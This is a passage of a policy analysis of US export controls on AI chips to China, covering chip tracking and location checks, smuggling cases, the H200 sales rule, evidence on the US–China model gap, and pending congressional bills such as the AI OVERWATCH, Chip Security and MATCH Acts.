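The deadline is the weak point, because a flight from southern China to Malaysia takes about four hours. An owner might be able to fly one chip back before the deadline, though probably not several.

| Method | Main cost | Would probably have caught | Could have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Staff and travel | Empty buildings, replicas if switched on | Servers moved before or after the visit |
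| Inventory audit | Records and staff time | Chips missing from a complete list | Undeclared warehouses, copied serial numbers |
| Video inspection | Secure cameras, staff time | Missing racks | Staged or generated video |
| Random return | Shipping, spare chips, embassy staff | Buyers that had diverted a sizable share | Single chips flown back in time |
| Delay check | Software and landmark servers | Replicas, distant chips, chips that went silent | Chips near a border, or rented to Chinese users |

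A delay check is cheap when many chips use it. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost less than $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. For a million chips, the landmarks would cost at most $12.50 per chip a year, while a B300 costs about $40,000. But the check can't follow a chip in a shipping container or a warehouse, which is where smugglers repacked the servers in the main cases. It would have shown only that the chips never started work where the buyer had promised, and BIS would still have needed an officer or a local partner to find out why.

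### The objections to tracking

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other industry groups asked Congress for a full technical review before it required tracking. Eastland reports that an industry group that includes Nvidia had also called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Critics noted that major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. Supporters replied that the necessary keys are already in Nvidia's chips, and IAPS estimated that a rollout could take as little as six months. Nvidia has since weakened the industry's argument by requiring its own software, though it hasn't shown that the software can withstand a determined smuggler.

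Nvidia's security objection was that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them too (see Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025)). A location check needs neither, and Fleet Intelligence has no way to turn a chip off. But some supporters want more. Both IAPS and the implementation outline discuss slowing or disabling chips that fail the check, which a government or a hacker could abuse. A false alarm could also shut down a legitimate data center. Congress could answer most of this objection by requiring location reports and forbidding remote shutdown.

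Monitoring software can have flaws. Lava found the B300s because their owners had left another Nvidia monitoring tool open to the internet, and it also found a bug that let outsiders crash that tool. Anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could also use a computer in Malaysia to reply for a chip in China. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes stronger physical protection for the key, which would require new hardware. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) explores recognizing a chip by the quirks of its hardware instead.

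A delay check intrudes on customers' privacy much less than Fleet Intelligence does. It reveals a rough location and nothing about the customer's data, while Fleet Intelligence also collects figures on how heavily customers use their chips, which could be commercially sensitive. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a version of the check in which the chip measures its own distance and reports only that it is in a permitted area. The Center for AI Safety argues that under the Chip Security Act, which would mandate tracking or inventory monitoring, companies would keep location data to themselves unless they found credible evidence of diversion. Having an American company hold the data instead of the American government may not reassure many foreign customers.

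China's top cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could serve as backdoors, which Nvidia denies. Even if Washington tracked only the chips it bars from sale to China, Chinese customers could suspect hidden controls in the chips they are allowed to buy. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the three months to October 2026, so this distrust could be expensive for the company.

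Elsewhere, the risk of lost sales looks smaller. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises the question of whether built-in controls would erode trust in American technology. A buyer who objects strongly enough could turn to Huawei, but Huawei can't meet demand even in China. Some sellers also see tracking as a way to keep selling in countries where sales now need licenses. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which has a regional office in Malaysia, said the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approved (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

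Tracking is least effective for chips that have already been sold. Nvidia has looked into supporting its older Hopper and Ampere chips, but owners have to install the tracking software themselves, and smugglers won't. If most lawful owners registered their old chips, investigators could focus on the serial numbers nobody had claimed. Those might lead them to the distributor who sold the chips, even though the chips themselves would be long out of reach.

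## Does denying China chips still serve its purpose?

Tracking could help keep more chips out of China, but whether that is worthwhile depends on what the United States wants to achieve. Officials and lawmakers have given at least four aims for the controls, and a sale can serve one aim while harming another.

### Four aims and how to measure them

| Aim | What would count as success | Effect of selling China many H200s |
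|---|---|---|
| Keep American technology out of weapons | Military laboratories can't get the chips they need | Harmful if any buyer helps the military |
| Slow China's leading AI developers | Chinese models arrive later than they would have without the controls | Harmful |
| Preserve an American lead | The best American models stay well ahead | Harmful, unless American developers gain even more from the sales |
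| Keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips | Chinese developers keep buying them and writing software for them | Helpful |

If the aim is to keep chips from China's military, a policy that stops 95 percent of shipments may still fail, because even a small number of chips matters. Elite Chinese universities and organizations linked to the military tried to buy the H200 on the gray market before its sale became legal, according to a Reuters review of more than 100 tenders and academic papers, cited in Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025).

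Slowing China's developers is the hardest aim to check, because it requires knowing how they would have done if they could buy chips freely. America's lead over China is easier to observe, but it also depends on how fast American companies improve. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in January 2026 that a lead in AI grows by itself because AI helps to improve other AI (*Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing*, 2026).

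Keeping China dependent on US chips conflicts with the other aims of the controls. Every H200 that Alibaba buys increases that dependence but makes it harder to slow Chinese AI. An official who doesn't commit to an aim in advance can therefore defend almost any result by citing whichever aim it served.

### The case that the threat has moved beyond chips

Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in The Washington Times (2026) that the contest has moved from training models to using them. A trained model can run on weaker chips if there are enough of them, and a country benefits by putting the model to work in factories, government offices and military units. Hsu thinks China's main problems in doing this are electricity, cooling, networks and organization, and that withholding a particular processor affects none of these for long.

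*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that developers increasingly improve their models through better algorithms, that the benefits of AI depend on how quickly people adopt it, and that small, specialized models can be valuable without the best chips.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the House China committee in April that Chinese policymakers care less about building an AI with general human abilities than about cheap models, wide adoption and robots (Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). Developers now download Chinese models more often than American ones from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. American officials who compare only training clusters could miss this loss of users.

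Hsu and Chatham House would both keep controls on computing power. Hsu would focus them on very large clusters and on military and surveillance uses, while Chatham House would add limits on training, cloud access and the queries people can run. BIS's November rule on remote access already does some of this.

Hsu's argument is weakest on supply. Running models on inferior chips takes a lot of chips, and Huawei can't get enough memory to make that many. Electricity is also a doubtful example, since Pottinger lists cheap and plentiful power among China's strengths.

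### The case that computing power is still the main constraint

Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told the April hearing that both countries have talented researchers, data and money, so computing power will decide the contest (Alperovitch (2026), in *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch*). He compared licensing AI chips for China to selling the Soviet Union rockets during the space race. He worries most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up their own development, because the first country to reach that point might gain a lead that nobody can close.

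People who hold this view see smuggling and renting chips abroad as reasons to enforce the controls better, because buyers wouldn't go to such trouble for chips that were useless to them. Alperovitch wants location checks, know-your-customer rules for cloud companies, more civil penalties and no licenses for advanced chips. Finer made a similar point in January, when he told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that export controls need constant adjustment. He also saw success in the fact that Chinese officials had moved the controls to the top of their list of grievances, beside Taiwan. Their complaints show that the controls hurt, but Beijing could resent them just as much if they did little to slow its AI.

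The April witnesses disagreed about which threat was most serious. Ro Khanna, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether it was distillation. Chan called distillation a major issue but ranked access to computing power alongside it, while Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute pointed to the theft of model weights, according to Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP.

### The case for selling older chips

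Nvidia and AMD argue that Chinese developers will use another company's chips if they can't get American ones. Developers who use Nvidia's chips write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software system, which makes it hard to switch. Huawei then loses sales and the customers whose complaints would help it improve. In the companies' view, the United States can keep the newest chips for itself, earn money from selling China older ones, and cut off the supply later.

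The Trump administration adopted much of this argument in December 2025. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials concluded H200 sales could slow China's push for independence without giving up the American lead in performance. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said controlled sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem".

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, defended Nvidia H200 sales to China before the House Science Committee on January 14, 2026. He called the H200 a "suboptimal chip" and said Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips would stay off limits, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). When Representative Bill Foster asked about nuclear weapons design and military logistics, Kratsios said China already had chips that could do such work. Representative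 Rich McCormick welcomed the sales as a way to keep American technology the standard.

Kratsios was probably right about weapons calculations that need only a few chips. His answer works less well for a military that wants to run AI across thousands of drones, sensors and offices, where a few hundred thousand more chips would help. Pottinger told the Foreign Affairs Committee the same day that China's policy of military-civil fusion makes it impossible to separate civilian and military uses, according to IANS's *US AI chip exports seen as tipping point in power race*.

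Selling China only older chips also poses a problem, because if the H200 is good enough to win Chinese customers from Huawei, it is good enough to train strong models. Jensen Huang came close to admitting this in December 2025, when he said that China wouldn't accept degraded chips and that Nvidia should offer the most competitive ones it could (The Japan News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* (2025)). Nvidia had at one point asked for permission to sell China Blackwell chips too, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

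Supporters of tighter controls also want the world to use American technology. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, gave that as a reason to deny China the best chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025). The two sides disagree about what Chinese companies would do with the chips. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress expects them to combine Nvidia chips with Chinese cloud services and models, and to sell the package abroad in competition with American companies (The Daily Upside's *Nvidia H200 Exports Boost Odds of a World*), which would benefit Nvidia but not Microsoft or OpenAI.

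The administration had also argued the opposite. The economist Oren Cass told the January hearing that denying adversaries advanced computing power was a matter of national security, then said he had copied those words from President Trump's AI Action Plan.

In written Senate testimony in December 2026, Huang still argued that America wins when the world's AI runs on American chips, though he added that the US should always get the most advanced ones first (Freedom Bunker's *Watch Live* (2026)). He also told senators that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics" (KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026)).

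### Chinese developers on the shortage

Chinese developers mostly agree that they lack computing power. At a Tsinghua University conference on January 10, 2026, Lin Junyang, a leading scientist at Alibaba, put the chance that a Chinese company would lead the world in AI within five years at 20 percent or less. Tang Jie, chief scientist at Zhipu, said the gap might even be widening. Yao Shunyu of Tencent blamed China's limited capacity to make chips. Pottinger quoted all three to Congress four days later. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and never money.

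These men have reasons to complain of a shortage, since it excuses a weak model and helps a company ask for state support. But they were speaking to a Chinese audience, and buyers of smuggled chips pay up to twice the normal price, which supports the complaints.

Many Chinese chips sit idle, which is evidence against a shortage. In July 2025, AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* cited media reports that as many as 80 percent might be unused. It attributed this to poor management, often by state-owned companies, and to data centers too unreliable to serve models at scale. The idle chips support Hsu's point about organization but don't disprove the shortage, since a developer who needs 10,000 connected chips can't do much with 100 idle ones in each of 100 cities.

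The new limits on foreign rentals gave a more direct sign in November 2026. Zhipu reportedly postponed model releases because it had less access to advanced chips, while data centers elsewhere in Asia had spare capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Moonshot canceled a $150 million contract to lease B300s, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. If Chinese companies could easily have replaced those chips at home, the rule would have had little effect on Zhipu's schedule. But these reports came within weeks of the rule, and the delay may be short.

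### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates of the gap in 2026 range from almost nothing to most of a year.

| Measure | When | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford AI Index | March | 2.7 percent |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | May | About eight months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, using LiveBench | October | 3 percent |
| Epoch AI | By late November | Six to seven months |
| Artificial Analysis index | Late November | 65 points against 47 |

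Stanford declared the AI gap between China and the US "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. Bloomberg Intelligence found that DeepSeek's gap with US rivals on LiveBench, a broad test of AI models, had shrunk from 15 percent early in the year to 3 percent, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4.

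A small difference in test scores can still represent several months of progress. If two models both score above 80 percent, their scores can't differ by much, but a harder test may separate them clearly. On the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. But Artificial Analysis had changed its methods in the preceding weeks, and Chinese models did badly on some of the tests it added.

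CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, ran private tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly equal to current American ones, but CAISI put it at the level of GPT-5, released eight months earlier, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. A good reason to prefer private tests is that developers can't prepare a model for questions they haven't seen. But The Decoder points out that CAISI may also have a political motive. CAISI said the gap between American and Chinese models was widening, while the Artificial Analysis index at the time showed it holding steady.

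A US lead of six to eight months is close to the average of about seven months since 2023. The clearest finding is that the lead has lasted without growing much, even as American companies built far larger clusters. The possible nine-month gap that Tom's Hardware mentions is a forecast, and it depends partly on American companies stopping distillation.

### Better methods and the cost of running models

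Chinese developers have found many ways to save computing power. DeepSeek's V3 uses only about 6 percent of its 671 billion weights for each token. Moonshot built its Kimi K2 Thinking model to store each weight in 4 bits instead of 8. At 4 bits, a model with a trillion weights needs about 500 gigabytes, which fits on four H200s instead of eight. Chan says American laboratories work on similar methods, but scarcity has made this work more central to Chinese research.

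Whether such savings defeat the controls depends on the aim. Chinese laboratories publish many of their methods, so an American company with ten times as many chips can use the same methods and stay ahead. But the number of chips needed for any fixed ability keeps falling. Suppose better methods cut that number by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take:

10,000 ÷ 3² ≈ 1,100 chips in two years

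10,000 ÷ 3³ ≈ 370 chips in three years

The second figure is less than half the number of H200s that Chinese customers may rent in one foreign data center without triggering a license requirement. Rising efficiency therefore makes it steadily harder to keep a given ability from a weapons laboratory, but it doesn't by itself shrink the American lead.

Demand for running models is a reason to think the controls still matter. Reasoning models and AI agents may generate thousands of words to finish a task, and a company pays for the computing each time someone uses them. After releasing R1 in 2025, DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand. A Tencent Cloud executive warned the same year that shortages could raise costs and slow adoption. AI Frontiers concluded that the controls had barely held back the quality of Chinese models but may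 have made it harder to offer them to many users.

The low price of Chinese AI services doesn't prove that the companies selling them have plenty of chips. DeepSeek V4 cost less than a comparable small OpenAI model in five of CAISI's seven tests, but Bloomberg Intelligence describes a price war among more than 1,100 Chinese language models and thinks the industry may not make a profit until 2030.

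Chinese chips are also better suited to running models than to training them, so Huawei can ease the shortage where demand is growing fastest. Hsu is right that running models doesn't require the best chips, but it does require more chips as use grows, so total supply matters more now than when the debate was mainly about training.

### What the evidence can't separate

Nobody can say how much of the American lead comes from the controls, because Chinese companies also spend less on AI. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, or nearly $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each. Chan counts limited capital as a constraint, while Liang and Alperovitch say money isn't the problem. Alibaba might spend much more if it could buy better chips, so the controls may be part of the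 reason its budget is smaller.

The seven-month gap also reflects how the United States has enforced the controls. Chinese developers have had smuggled chips, rented chips and American models to copy. They have also had legal imports, and in 2024 China bought about a million weaker Nvidia chips made for its market. The gap is therefore poor evidence that controls can't work, but it isn't strong evidence that stricter controls would work much better, because developers might respond with further gains in efficiency.

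Within a couple of months around November 2026, BIS restricted rentals, American companies strengthened their defenses against distillation, and stronger American models came out. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, any of these changes could be the reason, so a wider gap alone won't settle whether denying China chips still serves its purpose. The most useful evidence would come from inside companies such as Zhipu, which know what they planned to train and which chips they lost.

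Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term and may speed up Chinese chipmaking later. At the hearing he said they had "bought us some time", according to IANS. His view fits the evidence better than the claim that chips no longer matter or the claim that they explain everything.

### The H200 rule

The H200 policy should have tested whether selling older chips keeps China on American technology. Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would take 25 percent. On January 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below two limits:

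| Chip | TPP (limit: below 21,000) | Memory bandwidth (limit: below 6,500 GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | About 8,000 |

Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can read its memory. BIS evidently drew the limits just above the MI325X. A chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so Nvidia can't design a new one to fit just below the limits, as it did with the H800.

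The seller must certify that it will ship no more than half as many units of a given chip to China and Macau as it ships to American customers for use in the United States, and that the sale won't delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. The buyer must screen remote users, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the cap can be measured in chips or in total performance.

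Only exports from the United States qualify. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so they must enter the United States for testing before going to China, and the government collects a 25 percent import tariff on them. BIS still presumes denial if a Chinese company wants H200s for a data center in Malaysia. Kratsios presented this restriction as protection for American cloud companies abroad. The distinction is odd on security grounds, because American officials can visit a data center in Malaysia much more easily than one in Shenzhen.

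### Approvals and deliveries

Chip companies asked to send China 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and Commerce approved 879,868, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. To ship all 3.4 million under the cap, the companies would have had to supply at least 6.8 million to American customers. The approved chips amount to at least 880,000 H100-equivalents, about as much computing power as Epoch AI expects from all of Huawei's 2026 production.

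Alibaba got approval for 75,000 chips, Tencent for 150,000, and Didi, a ride-hailing company, for almost 100,000. The H200 may be worse than a Rubin chip, but 75,000 H200s working at 40 percent of their peak could complete a training run of 10^26 operations, enough to train a very large model, in about three weeks.

Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that Chris McGuire, the former export control official, called it "astonishing" that more than 30 percent of the approved chips were for companies that the Pentagon links to China's military. The timing of those links makes this less damning. According to Eastland and Ford, in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to its list in June 2026, apart from a brief listing in February that it withdrew, but Tencent had been on the list since January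 2025. Tencent's share of the approvals was about 17 percent, or roughly 150,000 chips. Approving those is hard to defend if the aim is to keep chips from the military.

None of the approved chips had shipped by May (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Beijing was the main obstacle. In January Chinese customs officials told shipping agents that H200s couldn't enter the country. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version of Groq* (2026) says that Beijing reportedly gave its approval in March and Nvidia restarted production. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that by May about ten companies had American permission but had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government. Officials in Beijing reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities because the chips had to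 pass through the United States, the arrangement that gave Washington its 25 percent.

Kessler told Congress in July that shipments had begun but were very few. In August Tencent and ByteDance each received 10,000 H200s for use only in Hong Kong, which is outside mainland China's customs border (BGR's *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch*).

Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter ending October 25. On November 17 it said it had stopped shipping them, but didn't say why or whether it would resume. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* cites a Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. At $30,000 each, those chips would cost $18 billion, but $2.4 billion buys only 80,000. Either Nvidia hadn't yet counted most of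 the waiting chips as sales, or the reported 600,000 is too high.

The episode counts against the argument for dependence. Chinese companies wanted the chips, but their government preferred to go without them. Hsu attributes this preference to repeated American controls, which taught China that Washington can withdraw a chip at any time. A supply that the United States can cut off gives it leverage only if China accepts the supply. Nvidia held more than 90 percent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese-made chips had 41 percent in 2025. Huawei is also making its newest chips easier to use with software written for CUDA.

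Too few H200s reached China to show how much the chips would have helped Chinese AI. Beijing could also refuse them without much harm to Chinese companies, because those companies could still rent newer Blackwell chips abroad. Renting them has been much harder since November 19. If Beijing now lets in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong, a likely reason will be that Blackwells have become harder to rent.

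## What changes has Congress considered?

BIS made H200 sales to China possible by changing a rule. It can change that rule again, or change its limits on renting chips abroad, without a vote in Congress. Several bills would limit the administration's freedom to make such changes. By December 5, 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three of them to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill: the AI OVERWATCH Act on chip sales, the Chip Security Act on tracking, and the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment. They had not yet released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it.

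### Why the GAIN AI Act failed in 2025

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, tried to use the defense bill in the same way a year earlier. His GAIN AI Act would have put American chip buyers ahead of Chinese ones. It would have required chip companies to fill outstanding US orders before exporting and barred them from offering foreign buyers a better price, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The Senate treated the measure as uncontroversial and included it in its defense bill, which passed 77 to 20 that October.

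An early, stricter text printed in the Congressional Record (2025) declared that US policy should be to deny export licenses for the most powerful AI chips, including those with a TPP of 4,800 or more, such as the H200. The declaration wouldn't have forced BIS to refuse a license, but it would have embarrassed the administration, which announced H200 sales to China in December.

Negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act from the final bill after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House, Lawfare reports. At the Senate hearing in December 2026, Senator Jim Banks told Jensen Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the act, according to Eastland. Part of the idea survived in the January 2026 rule on H200 sales, which makes sellers certify that exports to China won't delay American orders. Banks's office claims this requirement as a core principle of GAIN AI (*Banks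 Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026).

### What had changed by late 2026

The scandal over Huang and Megaspeed explains less of the turnaround than it seems to, because Congress was already advancing the bills. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an early version of the AI OVERWATCH Act in January 2026, by 42 votes to 2 according to The Lobby News, and advanced several export control bills in April. By mid-July, four months before the scandal broke, all three bills were in the Senate's "manager's amendment", a package of changes to the defense bill, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks.

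The new bills were also easier for a Republican to support. Trump had repeatedly said that China shouldn't get Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so Banks could present a sales ban as the president's own policy.

The scandal mattered mainly because it weakened opposition to the three measures. Eastland says the White House usually lobbies for changes when the House and Senate reconcile their defense bills, but this time the measures came through with few changes. The Republican leaders of both chambers had said in November that they expected new limits or saw growing support for them. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, Democrats had just won both chambers in the midterm elections, which gave Republicans a reason to settle the terms before January.

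Lawmakers also learned that Commerce shared its proposed conditions for H200 sales with Nvidia in early 2026, and that Nvidia collected edits from Alibaba and ByteDance. Kessler, the head of BIS, asked Nvidia's general counsel to present the Chinese companies' views to US agencies. These details come from a House committee's summary of the lawyer's testimony, described in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. It isn't clear whether Commerce adopted any of the edits. Agencies often consult the companies they regulate, but these conditions were supposed to protect the United States from misuse by the buyers.

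### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025. Banks and Elizabeth Warren introduced a Senate version with four colleagues on April 30, 2026. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) divides data center chips into two groups.

BIS would have to refuse every license to sell a "restricted" chip to a Chinese-headquartered company. A chip would be restricted if its TPP is 21,000 or more, the same limit as in the H200 rule, so the ban would cover Nvidia's B200. It would also cover any data center chip first marketed after January 1, 2026 with a TPP of at least 4,800. As under the H200 rule, a new chip designed to fall just below 21,000 wouldn't qualify for a license, so the best chips that China could lawfully buy would grow older every year.

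The rest are "covered" chips, which BIS could still license. They include the H200 and, because the bill also counts memory bandwidth, the weaker H20. At least 30 days before approving a sale, BIS would have to send two congressional committees the application and the proposed license. BIS would have to certify, among other things, that the government has no information linking the buyer to China's military, intelligence or surveillance work. That would probably rule out Tencent and Alibaba, since both are on the Pentagon's list.

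BIS would also have to certify that the sale won't harm America's lead over China in installed computing power. Read literally, that requirement is almost impossible to meet for a big order, since 100,000 H200s in Shanghai would add to China's total without adding to America's. The April text would also cancel existing licenses and freeze new ones until two weeks after Commerce sends Congress a national AI strategy. It sets no deadline for the strategy, so Commerce could prolong the freeze by delaying it.

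The version that went into the Senate package in July looks milder. According to Banks's summary, Commerce would certify that sales don't reduce American supply, divert foundry capacity, break existing controls or give unauthorized users remote access. BIS already sets similar conditions for the H200. The summary doesn't mention the canceled licenses or the freeze. If the summary is complete, the July version would mostly make BIS explain H200 sales to Congress, whereas the April bill could have ended them.

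Mast's version, filed in June as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), adds a way for Congress to block a sale by enacting a joint resolution within 30 days. Supporters compare this to congressional review of arms sales, but the president can veto a joint resolution, and Congress has never stopped an arms sale with one.

Advance notice would probably matter more. The House committee did not reveal Commerce's chip approvals for Chinese companies until November 2026, about six months after the period they covered. Under the bill, the committees would have seen each buyer and quantity a month before approval, in time to object.

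### Would the ban on advanced chips expire?

The ban has no end date in either the April or the June text, although news reports have described it as lasting "18 months", "at least 18 months" or "at least two years". The time limit applies to BIS's power to change the thresholds that determine which chips are restricted. BIS can't change them until 24 months after Commerce submits its AI strategy. After that it can raise them, but only if the change wouldn't harm national security, a majority of the interdepartmental licensing committee agrees and Congress gets 30 days' notice.

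The "two years" in Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026) probably refers to this waiting period. Senators then seem to have shortened it to 18 months in July, which fits Eastland's phrase "at least 18 months." The period starts with the strategy, not the president's signature, so if the Commerce Department took six months to write the strategy, the total wait would be two years from signing.

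But Banks's office wrote in July that the bill "extends" Trump's policy "for 18 months", which could also mean that the ban itself now expires after that period. Only the final text can settle this. If 18 months is a waiting period, a later administration would have to act to end the ban, but if it is an expiry date, a later Congress would have to act to keep it.

### Legal authority over rented chips

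The April version of AI OVERWATCH addressed remote access only indirectly. According to Eastland, the December version has the backing of Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, and contains provisions meant to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in overseas data centers.

McCormick had tried this before, in 2025, when he and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, proposed adding the Remote Access Security Act to the defense bill, according to Akin Gump's *House/Senate Defense Committees Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bills*. The act, sponsored by Representative Mike Lawler of New York, would amend the main export control law so that BIS can regulate remote access to a controlled item as well as its shipment. The House passed the act in January 2026.

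BIS has since issued its own rule on foreign rentals, so the bill would add less to the controls than it would have a year ago. It would still strengthen them in court, where data center operators may challenge BIS's broad reading of "transfer". A statute that plainly covers remote access would settle whether the controls apply to future rentals, but not whether operators broke the law before it passed. Depending on its wording, it could also let BIS regulate rentals from data centers in the United States, which the November rule doesn't cover.

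AI OVERWATCH would also loosen some controls. The April text would let "trusted" American companies send covered chips to most countries without a license if they keep ownership and control of the chips. To qualify, a company would need to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, check its customers, pass yearly audits and limit ownership from countries of concern to 10 percent. This test is stricter than the November rule's test for American companies, which depends mainly on where they are headquartered. A large cloud company could probably meet the bill's test, but a startup that rents most of its chips from a site in Norway might not.

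### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in 2025 to detect smuggling. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, filed the most detailed recent version in June 2026, as a separate *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The amendment would make Commerce require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips sent abroad. If Trump signed the text at the end of December, Commerce would have to report to Congress by late July 2027, propose rules by late September and finish them by the end of that year. Chips already abroad would generally be exempt unless someone moved them or transferred them again.

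A location check that times the chip's replies would satisfy the bill. So would regular audits at the buyer's site, or a statement from a reliable American company that it controls all the chips and can account for them. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. This flexibility helps honest owners whose chips can't connect to outside servers. It also means much depends on how Commerce defines an acceptable count, as Nvidia's incomplete audit of Megaspeed showed.

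Huizenga's text answers some of the industry's objections. It states that the bill doesn't direct Commerce to require hardware changes, a kill switch, or a feature that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. But it doesn't forbid Commerce from requiring them, so a company worried about remote shutdown would have good reason to ask for a prohibition.

The text of the bill also protects privacy less than the Center for AI Safety's account suggests. Huizenga's version allows Commerce to keep a registry of every exported chip's location and current user, and to demand that information from anyone who designs, sells, ships or guards the chips. Such a registry would have made Megaspeed's missing chips much easier to find. It would also give the US government a map of the world's AI data centers, which foreign customers may dislike more than the location check itself.

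Commerce could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if its other powers couldn't deal with competition from foreign chips. It would have to send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis 30 days before issuing a waiver.

### The MATCH Act

Members of both chambers introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026. It would restrict sales of deep ultraviolet lithography machines and advanced etching tools to China and widen US authority over foreign-made equipment, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, filed a House amendment in June that also aimed to stop Chinese toolmakers from using American and allied technology. Under the bill, American officials would first negotiate with allied governments, and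 the administration would then have to impose the controls on foreign companies itself.

Equipment makers have already won one concession. Earlier drafts would have forbidden companies such as ASML to service certain machines already in China. Under the December version, the companies would need US permission instead, Eastland reports. BIS could refuse every request, which would have the same effect as a ban, but it could also grant permission as part of a trade deal.

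ASML has told investors to expect about 20 percent of this year's revenue from China, so it has a lot to lose from a law that bound every toolmaker. For the American toolmakers, such a law would at least stop their less restricted Dutch and Japanese rivals from taking their customers.

Allied governments can object that the bill sets a deadline on a negotiation and then overrules them if they disagree. In 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of two ASML models that the United States had begun to control, which showed how much it values its own authority. The sponsors answer that China keeps buying whatever the allies still sell. Gaps between national rules did let Chinese factories stock up on machines, but American engineers can't install or repair ASML's scanners, so a control that the Dutch resent could be hard to enforce.

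### Distillation and rewards for informants

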